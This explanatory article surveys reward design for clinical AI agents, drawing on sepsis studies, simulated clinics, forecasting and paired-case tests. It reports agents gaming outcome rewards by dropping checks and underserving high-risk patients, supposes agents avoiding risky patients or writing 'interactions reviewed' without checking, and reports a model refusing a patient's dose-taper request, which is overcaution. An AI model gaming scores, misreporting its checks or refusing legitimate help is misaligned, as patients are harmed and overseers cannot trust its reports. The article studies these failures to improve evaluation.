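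| Treats everyone and checks everyone | 2,000 | 66 | 3.3% |
| Treats everyone and checks nobody | 2,000 | 110 | 5.5% |
| Turns away high-risk patients and checks nobody | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |

The doctor who turns away the sickest patients and never makes the check has the lowest crude harm rate. Risk adjustment corrects this. Based on the average harm rate for each risk group in that example, the careful doctor has 66 harms against an expected 77.2, while the selective doctor has 10 against an expected 9.2.

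But risk adjustment misses whatever the record omits, so a ranked surgeon still gains by declining to operate on a patient who looks frailer than their record suggests. The surgeon's score also leaves out what happens to that patient afterwards. Surgeons may not act on this incentive, and a public ranking could also help patients find better surgeons or push weaker ones to improve. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow everyone who might have needed the operation, including the patients surgeons turned away.

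Financial penalties for readmissions raise a similar difficulty. A hospital can reduce readmissions by preparing patients better for going home or by refusing to readmit some who need to come back, so an evaluator also has to count deaths outside the hospital.

### Which of these mistakes would an agent repeat?

An agent trained on outcomes has no memory of an upsetting delivery and no reputation to protect. Developers can also control how strongly it reacts to a single case. An agent that updated its policy heavily after every patient would behave much like the obstetricians, but developers can combine many cases into each update. In a batch of 1,000 warfarin prescriptions, each with a 2% risk of a bleed, the number of bleeds will usually be anywhere from 11 to 29 by chance alone, so one more bleed should barely affect the policy.

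Averaging can't correct a reward that includes some harms and omits others. Such a reward could recreate the asymmetry in Ontario even though an agent feels no regret, because reviewers can trace a bleed to a prescription much more easily than a stroke to a prescription that nobody wrote. Suppose they trace 90% of the bleeds that warfarin causes but only 10% of the strokes that follow when an agent withholds it. With the earlier figures, prescribing warfarin to 1,000 patients causes 10 bleeds and brings 9 penalties, while withholding it leads to 50 strokes and brings 5 penalties. Training would favour withholding the drug, although this leads to 20 more harms in total.

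Counting every stroke and bleed, traced or not, would avoid this mistake. If a bleed counts as much as a stroke, patients have 50 harms per 1,000 without warfarin and 30 with it. By the formula for comparing two rates, detecting this difference would take about 1,500 patients in each group. An agent can therefore learn from outcomes whether to use a common drug with large effects, if the groups are comparable. A single check usually changes the total far less, which is why the earlier calculation required about 190 million encounters in each group.

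The habit of avoiding risky patients would carry over to agents too. Many agents will be able to refer cases to a doctor, and an agent scored only on the patients it keeps could learn to refer anyone who looks likely to do badly. Some of those referrals would be sensible. To discourage the others, a developer would have to include referred patients in the score and deduct points for the doctors' time.

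A doctor who hears that a patient bled can read the chart, notice the antibiotic and resolve to ask about other medicines next time. The Ontario figures can't show how often doctors do this. An outcome reward doesn't give an agent the same opportunity, because a low score doesn't explain what went wrong.

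## What have agents trained on outcomes learned to do?

Researchers have trained agents on patients' survival since at least 2017, mostly to treat sepsis, an infection that causes life-threatening organ damage. In intensive care, doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The right balance between the two is still uncertain, so researchers have looked for it in records that show which patients survived.

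The best-known of these agents is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as vital signs and drug doses. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the system, explains that a clustering algorithm sorted this data into 750 patient states. In each state the agent could choose among 25 actions, each combining one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressor.

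The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The method used data from 13,666 admissions at one American hospital to estimate how patients in each state fared after each action. It then calculated which action led to the highest expected reward, without any labels showing which doses were good.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the agent's policy on the records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They used deaths in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available. They estimated the average reward at 84.5 under the agent's policy and 56.9 under the doctors' policy. The agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the agent's policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to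 give the doses the agent recommended.

### Had the AI Clinician found better treatment?

The estimated benefit is suspiciously large. If each survivor counts as +100 and each death as −100, averages of 56.9 and 84.5 correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. Adjusting the doses of two existing treatments would therefore prevent nearly two-thirds of deaths. Yet Komorowski and colleagues write that attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had uniformly failed over the previous 10 to 15 years.

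The finding about matching doses is also weak evidence, because a dangerous rule could produce the same pattern. Doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients, so patients whose treatment matched a rule of never giving them would have the lowest mortality. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, describes a similar comparison of doses and mortality for an earlier sepsis agent by Raghu and colleagues. That agent also received its reward only at the end, for survival.

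Jeter and colleagues raised a related objection in a 2019 re-analysis, which found that a policy of giving no drugs usually had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this was an artefact of the evaluation method. The method gives weight to patients whose actual treatment agreed with the policy being evaluated, and patients who receive no drugs are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias did not favour the AI Clinician, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

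The reply explains the zero-drug result well, but it also shows that the method can make a policy look good because of the patients it selects. Recommending more drugs rules out only the simplest form of this bias. Patients in the training data had about 14 steps each. If doctors had a 70% chance of agreeing with the agent at each step, independently of the other steps, only about 0.7% of patients would have matching treatment throughout. Agreement probably runs in streaks, so the real share may be higher, but the estimate of the policy's performance still depends heavily on a minority of patients who may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show. Rhee's stroke study had the same problem.

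Komorowski and colleagues offered two further reassurances. They reported that the agent recommended actions that doctors really took. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had received it, so there is little evidence about its effects. They also ran a simulation that predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. But the simulation treated patients according to the doctors' policy, so the match shows that the model can reproduce what happened under doctors, which is much easier than predicting what would happen under the agent.

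Their defence of the reward itself is stronger. Jeter and colleagues had suggested scoring the agent on short-term goals such as blood pressure, but Komorowski and colleagues pointed to trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels and ultimately worsened survival. A reward for 90-day survival gives no credit for improving these measures if the patient dies within that time. They also criticised the re-analysis for using a different model and only 5,366 patients. Because all of these patients had received both treatments, the re-analysis leaves out the decision whether to start a drug at all.

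Both sides agreed that patient safety came first. Komorowski and colleagues had recently helped Gottesman and others write guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was far from ready for use, and they had tested it only on old records.

A more recent comparison, in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gives further reason for doubt. Wu and colleagues trained a version of the AI Clinician on newer records and compared it with doctors on 725 stays. Under safety rules derived from expert practice, 2.34% of its actions were extreme overdoses, versus 0.19% of the doctors'. Two of three methods for estimating the policy's value put it above the doctors, and the third put it below. Wu and colleagues were presenting a competing system, but that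 doesn't explain why the three estimates disagree.

### Learning what to avoid

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi and colleagues used deaths to identify which treatments to avoid rather than which to choose. They defined a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. The more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead end, the less often a policy should choose it. If that probability is 80%, for example, the policy should choose the treatment at most 20% of the time.

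Identifying dangerous treatments requires less from the data than finding the best treatment. Records in which many patients die after a certain dose can be evidence against that dose, even if no doctor ever tried the best alternative. Confounding remains a problem, since a treatment that doctors reserve for dying patients will also seem to lead to dead ends. For the patient on warfarin, the method could at most teach an agent to avoid trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. It could not mark a skipped check as dangerous, because a skipped check is not a treatment and so has no entry in the record.

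### A language model that practises on simulated sepsis

An agent trained only on past records never observes the effects of its own choices. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) calls this the fundamental challenge, because effective policies need further training on data collected while the policy is in use. The paper responds by attaching a confidence level to each recommendation.

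Wu and colleagues instead built a simulator from the records of 20,092 intensive care stays. It predicts how a patient's condition will change after a given dose and whether the patient will die. Their agent, SepsisAgent, is a small language model that proposes several doses, looks at the simulated response to each, and chooses one. Its reward combined survival in the simulator, improvement in organ function and lactate along the way, and a penalty for breaking treatment guidelines.

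Training had three stages. The model first learned from written examples to predict patient outcomes and to reason about treatment. It then imitated worked examples of using the simulator that ended in the doctors' actual choices. It learned from rewards only in the last stage. The table shows one of the three estimates of policy value and two measures of safety.

| Model | Estimated value | Doses within guidelines | Extreme under- or overdoses |
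|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.34 | 78.0% | 2.75% |
| After written examples | 7.17 | 88.0% | 1.09% |
| After imitation | 6.81 | 96.9% | 0.51% |
| After rewards | 11.14 | 98.0% | 0.22% |

Almost 90% of the fall in extreme doses happened before the model received any reward. The reward stage mainly raised the estimated value, and because the reward combined survival with guidelines and organ function, nobody can tell how much survival contributed. The simulator may also have learned the confounding in its records, such as the lower doses that dying patients receive in comfort care.

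Other researchers have also supplemented or replaced the final outcome. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* calls mortality a "sparse outcome" and instead uses the predicted odds of death at each step. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which studies how AI advice affects critical care physicians, judges their choices by experts' ratings of each treatment.

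All these agents learned from patients whom doctors had treated, not from the results of treating patients themselves. The sepsis agents also receive the patient's measurements without having to ask for them, so their training can't show whether an outcome reward teaches an agent to look for a danger.

### Three simulated clinics

Murphy and Saenz tested this directly in simulated clinics, where the agent starts with an incomplete case and has to decide what to ask, when to stop and what to do. Each question is a clinical check and is recorded, so the researchers could count the agent's checks.

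| Task | Decision | Findings the agent can ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Medication refills | Approve, change, refuse or escalate a repeat prescription | 12, such as declining kidney function |
| Diagnostics | Choose between routine care, intermediate options and emergency treatment for chest or abdominal pain | 18, such as a heart tracing |
| Dose titration | Give no, reduced or full anticoagulant treatment | 6, such as earlier bleeding |

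Every patient has a hidden condition, such as no, moderate or high risk. When the agent has decided, it receives this reward:

R = U − 0.03 × (number of questions)

U is the value the researchers assigned by hand to the chosen action for a patient with that hidden condition. Each question subtracts 0.03 to represent the delay and burden of asking, so an agent that asks three questions and then chooses an action with a value of 0.90 receives 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81.

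Because Murphy and Saenz built the simulator, they knew every probability in it and could calculate the ideal strategy exactly. This strategy, which they call the oracle, is to ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve the decision by more than the penalty for asking. In diagnostics, it averages about 3.9 questions per case.

The researchers trained MedGemma, a medical language model with four billion parameters, on 300 cases per task using GRPO. They then tested the agents on 60 new cases per task.

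### What the outcome reward taught

In diagnostics, training on the outcome reward alone raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285, but the number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8 per case and the score on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. Asking fewer questions avoided about 0.020 in deductions per case, which accounts for more than half of the 0.034 improvement.

For example, when a high-risk patient has abdominal pain, the oracle asks about four findings and starts emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. With one such patient, the trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17. Admission is a middle option that works tolerably for most patients but badly for this one.

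The reward helps explain why the agent settled for this. Before the penalty for asking questions, emergency treatment earned 0.95 for this patient and admission earned 0.20, a difference of 0.75. Suppose that three more questions would always reveal an emergency but would help nobody else. If one patient in 30 is an emergency, as in the test cases, asking everyone adds an average of 0.025 per patient and subtracts 0.09. Asking everyone raises the average reward only if more than 12% of patients are emergencies. The oracle does better because it keeps asking only when earlier answers are worrying, and it also uses the answers to treat moderate cases better. An agent has only a handful of emergencies to learn that pattern from, while the penalty in every case can train it to ask fewer questions.

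The test set contained only two high-risk patients, so the fall from 0.160 to 0.098 is more an example than a reliable estimate. The evidence is stronger for the fall in the number of questions, which appeared in all three training runs. Training also helped somewhat with the 35 moderate cases. The share in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the oracle's score rose from 26% to 38%.

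In the refill task, training on 800 example conversations first made the model more careful. It asked 2.8 questions, up from the original model's 2.2, and its score on the seven high-risk cases rose from 0.151 to 0.195. Its average score fell from 0.386 to 0.318 because it asked too many questions about patients in no danger. Outcome training then raised the average to 0.431 by cutting the questions to 1.3, but the high-risk score fell to 0.032, well below the original model's, so the average alone would have made the training look successful.

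Even a separate measure for high-risk refills could have hidden the problem if it counted only the best attempt at each one. For every high-risk refill, at least one of the trained agent's twelve attempts still came close to the oracle's score. But the typical attempt was poor, and a patient would get only one attempt.

In titration, questions fell from 2.8 to 1.4, but the score for the six patients at high risk of a clot rose from 0.396 to 0.627. Murphy and Saenz attribute this to a habit of treating aggressively without much information. This habit suits patients who need full treatment but endangers those likely to bleed. The agent that avoids missed strokes by admitting nearly everyone who is dizzy behaves similarly.

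### Adding a reward for informative questions

Murphy and Saenz also tried a process reward. After each answer, they calculated how uncertain the patient's hidden condition still was, using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is known. A question earned credit for the entropy it removed, and a repeated question earned none. During training, the reward became:

R = U − 0.03 × (number of questions) + λ × (entropy removed)

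The number λ sets how much credit an agent gets for information. Unlike the shaping described earlier, this credit doesn't cancel out over a case, because some attempts end with less uncertainty than others. So it can change which policy is best, and Murphy and Saenz don't claim otherwise. They left the credit out of testing so that an agent could not score well just by collecting information.

They also tried separating asking questions from deciding. At first, the model can only ask questions, and it is rewarded for making the patient's condition identifiable. It then decides using only the answers it has collected. The table shows the results in diagnostics.

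| Agent | Average score | High-risk score | Moderate cases with a near-ideal attempt | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| With information credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate asking, best checkpoint | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separate asking, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

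Information credit clearly helped with moderate cases, where another finding often changes the right decision. In high-risk cases, it kept outcome training from lowering the agents' score, but the score of 0.157 was still no better than the untrained model's. The agents asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions in these cases, fewer than in the average case, so the credit did not teach them to investigate emergencies.

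Separating the two jobs produced the best high-risk score, but only at a checkpoint that the researchers had picked using the test cases. By the end of training, the agent had lost this advantage but still asked the extra questions. It also kept questioning patients who had nothing seriously wrong. At the best checkpoint, the share of these patients for whom at least one attempt scored close to the oracle had dropped from 48% to 4%.

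The titration task shows how sensitive the result is to λ. Asking a useful question in that task removes about 0.33 units of entropy, which earns a credit of 0.33λ, and incurs a penalty of 0.03.

| λ | Credit minus price | Questions | Average score | High-clot-risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.030 | 1.4 | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | −0.020 | 1.2 | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | +0.003 | 2.7 | −0.036 | 0.556 |
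| 0.2 | +0.036 | 4.1 | −0.091 | 0.446 |

The agent nearly stopped asking questions when the penalty for each one exceeded the credit, and asked too many when the credit exceeded the penalty. At λ = 0.1 the two almost balanced, and the agent asked about as many questions as the oracle, which averages 2.8. However, its average score was lower than with no credit, and slightly lower than the untrained model's −0.022. Even the oracle scores only 0.075 higher in this task than always choosing the same action, so careful questioning could raise the score only slightly. A developer could find the balance because the simulator supplies both numbers, but in a real clinic nobody knows exactly how much uncertainty a question about bleeding removes.

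In the refill task, the credit only delayed the decline. At an early checkpoint, the high-risk score was 0.205 with the credit and −0.007 without it. By the end of training, the score had fallen to 0.043 with the credit, close to the 0.032 without it.

### Can training restore a missing check?

An agent may rarely consider an emergency if its training examples included few cases of it. Murphy and Saenz created such an agent for diagnostics by removing 70% of the high-risk examples from its training data. It averaged a respectable 0.337 on a larger set of 200 cases, but −0.285 on the 14 high-risk cases.

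Neither information credit nor separate asking made the agent take the correct approach reliably. Further training with information credit raised the high-risk score to 0.092, so the agent avoided the worst mistakes more often. But the share of high-risk cases in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the oracle's score fell from 100% to 14%, and the average score fell to 0.236. Training with separate asking raised the high-risk score to 0.040, but the agent again asked too many questions when patients were in no danger.

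When the researchers removed all the high-risk examples, the agent did not choose emergency treatment in any attempt, so reinforcement learning had no correct behaviour to strengthen. The same is true of the earlier example, in which an agent skips the check in all eight attempts.

### How far do these results carry over?

The cases are synthetic and much simpler than real ones. Every finding is either present or absent, the simulated patients always answer correctly, and no clinician validated the values in the reward. The researchers used one small model and repeated only the main diagnostics comparison, with three training runs for each method. A larger model with more training might learn the oracle's strategy.

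Each question also carried a penalty, and the researchers did not report training without one, so the experiments show how an agent behaves when an outcome reward competes with a penalty for checking. Without the penalty, the agent would have had less reason to drop questions, though it might have asked about everything. Most developers will face a similar tradeoff, since long conversations take time and computing power.

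In other ways, learning from outcomes was much easier in the simulated clinics than in real ones. The agent received its score as soon as it decided, and the score depended on the patient's true condition and the chosen action, so mishandling an emergency always lost reward. No other doctor could rescue the patient or cause the harm, and no reviewer had to work out whom to blame. If an agent drops its checks even when every mishandled emergency immediately lowers its score, it is unlikely to keep them when nearly all omissions go unpunished, as in the illustrative figures used earlier.

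### Learning to forecast

Training on outcomes has worked better for a different task, predicting what will happen later in a patient's hospital stay. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained a language model to do this in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*. They put the notes from each of 702 intensive care admissions in order and cut them at a random point. A second model used the notes before the cut to write questions, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and the notes after the cut to answer them. This produced 6,900 questions.

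The model being trained saw only the earlier notes and gave a probability p that the event would happen. Its reward was log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not. If a patient needed dialysis, the reward was −0.36 for a forecast of 70% and −1.61 for a forecast of 20%. A model gets the highest average reward by giving its actual estimate of the probability.

Training reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, from 0.199 to 0.145 on 500 new questions. The trained model did about as well as GPT-5, which scored 0.146. Always predicting the average rate of events scores 0.200, so the untrained model was hardly better than that. Its main fault was poor calibration, meaning that its probabilities didn't match how often events happened. Training also made the model better at ranking cases by risk. When the event happened in only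 one of two cases, the model gave that case the higher probability 80% of the time, up from 70%.

Forecasts avoid several of the problems that make harm a poor training signal. Every question has an answer, and the 75% of events that did not happen were as useful for scoring as the 25% that did. Unlike a treatment, a forecast also doesn't change what happens to these patients, so one real outcome can be used to score any number of forecasts. GRPO compared four forecasts for each question, and each could earn a different reward from the same outcome.

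The evidence is limited because the records came from one hospital and the answers depended on the second model reading the notes correctly. Turtel and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have seen these records, or work based on them, during their original training. Their earlier study of news events, *Future-as-Label* (2026), avoided this problem by using only events that took place after the model's original training data ended. In that study, the same approach improved the Brier score on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus from 0.247 to 0.179. Turtel and both coauthors of the clinical study have a commercial interest in the result, since they work for Lightning Rod Labs and trained the model with its software.

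The researchers also report that the trained model reasons better. A judge model compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's reasoning to the original model's 84% of the time. But the same judge had written the questions and answered them from the later notes, and it could assess only the text, not whether the trained model had weighed the evidence it mentioned.

Perera and colleagues distinguish between asking what will happen and asking what should be done. Many questions in the clinical study concern doctors' decisions, such as whether they will start a vasopressor. A model can answer these well by learning what doctors usually do, even when the doctors are wrong. If doctors at this hospital often overlooked a certain diagnosis, an accurate model would predict that they will overlook it again.

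Even a perfect forecast of harm doesn't show whether a check would prevent it. Suppose two patients on warfarin each have a 10% risk of bleeding. One has just started trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and switching to another antibiotic would reduce the risk to 3%. The other has a bleeding disorder, and changing antibiotics would not help. A perfect forecaster predicts 10% for both and receives the same average reward for each, although only the first patient would benefit from a drug interaction check.

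## How can outcome data be used without scoring each case by its ending?

Harm data from large groups can show which checks are worth making. A developer can then reward those checks immediately instead of waiting to see which patients are harmed. A forecast of harm, however, doesn't identify the patients whom a check would help.

### What is a check worth?

In this design, outcomes set the weights of a process reward. A check is worth the harm it prevents on average, multiplied by the severity of that harm:

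Value = (risk of harm without the check − risk with it) × severity

In the earlier example, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole caused 30 extra bleeds per 10,000 patients on warfarin, an added risk of 0.003. Suppose an agent that skips the check chooses this drug for 20% of warfarin patients who need an antibiotic, and an agent that makes the check never does. The check then prevents 0.2 × 0.003 = 0.0006 bleeds per patient, or six per 10,000 patients.

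The developer also needs a scale of severity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of AI advice to doctors, counts a moderate harm as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as 24. If a bleed is severe, the check's benefit equals preventing 0.0006 × 24 = 0.0144 mild harms. Suppose the developer treats the computing time and delay of one check as equal to 0.001 mild harms, and so would accept 1,000 checks to prevent one mild harm.

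| Check | Harms prevented per check | Severity | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin interaction, in patients on warfarin who need an antibiotic | 0.0006 | 24 | 0.0144 | 0.001 |
| The same check in everyone who needs an antibiotic, if 1% take warfarin | 0.000006 | 24 | 0.00014 | 0.001 |
| Bedside examination for stroke, in dizzy patients | 0.002 | 24 | 0.048 | 0.01 |
| An interaction that causes mild nausea | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

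The stroke figure assumes that 4% of dizzy patients have a stroke, that in half of those cases the examination finds a stroke the agent would otherwise have missed, and that finding one prevents severe harm one time in ten. On these numbers, the first and third checks are worth making. The second isn't worth making for warfarin alone, but a single look at the patient's medicines covers many interactions. If ten of them were equally valuable to check, that look would be worth 0.0014, slightly more than enough to justify it.

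Whether a check is worthwhile can depend on the severity scale. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because they gave stable rankings of AI models, not because anyone had found a severe harm to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. If a severe harm counted as only 5 mild ones, the benefit of the warfarin check would still be three times its burden, but the benefit of the stroke examination would only equal its burden.

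Harm rates can come from trials or from linked hospital records, including SPADE analyses of missed diagnoses. They have to be rates for patients who go unchecked, because recorded rates are lower where checks have prevented harm.

Developers already assign costs to checks that leave a record. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent for correctly diagnosing four abdominal diseases while accounting for the cost of each test. A program can also confirm such checks without a judge. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated health record in which software searches the patient's chart for the order or note that the task required. The result can serve as a training reward.

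Software can't detect a check that leaves no trace, so even with good weights the developer still needs a way to tell whether the agent made the check.

### Planting the hazard

A seeded case is a test case where a developer has placed a known hazard. For instance, the simulated patient takes warfarin, and the developer checks which antibiotic the agent prescribes. The developer doesn't need to simulate a bleed, so luck doesn't affect the score.

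This makes training far more efficient. If the agent makes the check in two of eight attempts, those two score 1 and the other six score 0, so the group contains a clear signal. When the score depended on a recorded and attributed bleed, more than 97% of groups contained no signal.

Simulated patients can also answer any question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used real hospital records, which contain only the tests ordered at the time. When their agent requested a test that was missing from the record, the software prompted it to choose something else.

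In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated patients. In one case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips because of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started two weeks earlier. She says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the agent asks for its name. Other patients play down the symptoms of an emergency or resist advice to go to hospital.

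After each conversation, another Gemini model, given the correct diagnosis, graded the transcript and the agent's documents. The agent could earn up to 3 points, with 1 point for the management plan, two-thirds of a point for the diagnosis, and the rest for history-taking, communication, documentation and style. The grader deducted points for dangerous failures. In the hardest cases, the agent lost 2 points for missing a critical question and 3 for missing a red flag, meaning a warning sign of serious illness. One missed red flag could therefore cancel an otherwise perfect score. But deductions were capped at 3 points, so an agent that missed a red flag lost no more points for also recommending a dangerous drug.

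In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to train a smaller Gemini model for first psychiatric interviews. They rewarded the agent for its assessment, diagnosis, treatment plan, rapport and documentation, and penalised unsafe or incomplete work. Their simulated patients revealed some important facts only after the agent had built trust and asked the right question. The table shows how often the agents failed in new simulated cases.

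| Failure | General medicine, before | After | Psychiatry, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Recommended something contraindicated | 21.5% | 16.5% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Judged the case less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% | 30.5% | 12.9% |

The two studies defined these failures differently, so their rates aren't comparable. In general medicine, the fall in contraindicated actions could be due to chance. The standard behind the psychiatric figure for critical questions is stricter than it looks, because missing any item on a long checklist counted as a failure.

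The agents in both studies learned to ask more questions, whereas Murphy and Saenz's agents, trained with an outcome reward, learned to ask fewer. A likely reason is that Liévin and colleagues scored history-taking directly and penalised long conversations only from 30 turns. The typical conversation grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training. Without the length penalty, the agent went through exhaustive lists of symptoms, so a reward for asking questions still needs a penalty for asking too many.

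### Did the gains survive outside the simulator?

The general medicine agent also did better on tests its developers had not used for training. On a benchmark in which simulated patients return for three visits, its score for management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%. The improvement was statistically significant on five of the six measures. Clinicians compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which agent had conducted which, and preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of the pairs. But none of these tests showed whether real patients would come to less harm.

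Schmidgall and colleagues used conditions somewhat closer to those of a clinic, with 32 psychiatrists playing the patients in 60 scenarios. They played each scenario once with the trained agent and once with the original model, and other psychiatrists rated the transcripts. The trained agent received the higher rating in 76.7% of the scenarios, but the raters considered its recommended treatment comprehensive and appropriate in only 46.7% of consultations.

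Training raised the same automatic grader's score by 0.34 with simulated patients but by only 0.21 with psychiatrists playing the patients, so the simulator overstated the improvement. It was also a poor guide to which scenarios had improved, since the gains in individual scenarios hardly correlated between the two settings (0.14, with an interval that included zero). A developer could reasonably use the simulator to choose between two agents, but not to conclude that an agent now handles a particular hazard safely.

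Seeded cases are also limited because reward training can strengthen only what an agent sometimes does. Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on seven kinds of medical calculation. Before training, the model found the right answer within twelve attempts on only 3.4% of the training problems that involved converting drug doses. After training with only rewards for correct answers, its test accuracy on dose conversions was 7.5%. When the researchers first trained the model on about 2,000 worked examples covering all the tasks, that accuracy reached 75%, and rewards then raised it to 80%. An agent that never considers stroke probably needs worked examples that do before seeded cases can help.

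Developers also can't plant hazards they don't know about. If most training cases involving warfarin include a dangerous interaction, the agent may learn to warn everyone who takes warfarin.

### Two records that differ in one fact

A developer can test for such habits with paired cases. The agent receives two records that are identical except that one patient takes warfarin. Both contain a reason to prefer trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, such as a laboratory result showing that it works well against the infection. If the agent weighs the interaction between the two drugs, its decision should differ between the two records.

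| Agent | Patient on warfarin | Patient not on warfarin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the interaction | Avoids the antibiotic or adds INR tests | Prescribes it normally | Both right |
| Never considers it | Prescribes it normally | Prescribes it normally | One right |
| Avoids this antibiotic out of habit | Avoids it | Avoids it | One right |

An ordinary seeded case contains only the first patient, so the agent in the last row would pass. The pair exposes it.

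When a check leaves no trace, comparing an agent's prescriptions for two records that differ only in whether the patient takes warfarin gives better evidence than the agent's stated reasoning. The agent can write "interactions reviewed" in both records whether or not it checked. If the prescription changes when only the warfarin changes, the warfarin must have influenced the decision, even if the agent never mentions it. The developer should run each record several times, since the answer can vary. Avoiding the antibiotic in nine of ten runs with warfarin and one of ten without is convincing evidence of that influence, while avoiding it in nine of ten runs on both records shows that the agent usually avoids the antibiotic regardless of warfarin.

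*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026), an example of this approach, reports that models answered correctly for both patients in a pair only 20.0% of the time on average. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 48.3% of the time. When models were right about only one patient, it was more than twice as likely to be the one who needed the warning. They had learned to warn about a drug but not to recognise when the warning was unnecessary, and models specialised in medicine had the same difficulty.

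An agent should also ignore changes that don't matter. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 cases by altering details that specialists judged irrelevant to the recommendation. Every model performed worse on the variants. An agent that changes its prescription whenever anything in the record changes would appear to check for warfarin, so developers need irrelevant edits as a control.

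Good pairs of cases are hard to write. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. One good edit changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct starting dose of the blood thinner heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Other edits failed because they changed several details at once, left the correct answer unchanged, or asserted the new answer without supporting it. A clinician should therefore review model-written pairs.

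*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used more loosely matched pairs of questions to compare how models answer patients and doctors. In one pair, a patient had ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, and nobody would renew the prescription. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one to a psychiatrist who asked about such a patient. Each pair also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, so, as Gringras acknowledges, the gap reflects all these differences and not just who was asking.

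Even a perfect pair of cases can't show whether an agent weighed the risk or followed a rule. The agent might have memorised that warfarin and this antibiotic don't mix, and pass the test without considering anything else about the patient. More versions of the case can help distinguish the two. In one, the patient stopped taking warfarin a month ago, so the antibiotic is safe again. In another, every alternative is unsuitable, so the right decision is to prescribe the antibiotic with extra INR tests. If an agent gets all of these right, it arguably matters little whether we call its method a habit.

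Comparing pairs also fails to detect checks that properly leave the decision unchanged. If a doctor considers a small risk and accepts it, both patients should get the same prescription, so the test can't tell whether the doctor considered the risk or overlooked it.

### Scoring the written steps

A cheaper option is to grade the agent's reasoning with a process reward model, which is trained to judge each intermediate step. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models in medicine, describes one called Med-PRM. After each step of a written argument, Med-PRM estimates the probability that the step deserves a plus instead of a minus. The benchmark counts the step as correct if that probability is at least 50%.

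Marking each sentence the agent writes can catch a false claim about warfarin, but a true sentence gets a positive mark whether or not it influenced the prescription. An omitted check is harder to penalise because there is no sentence to mark. The grader has to notice that a later step relies on something the agent never considered.

Rubrics avoid scoring a case by its ending by listing in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, for instance, grades health conversations against criteria written by doctors. NOHARM also assigns a harm to each missing item. Its 100 cases are based on questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Expert physicians rated 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or higher counts as an omission.

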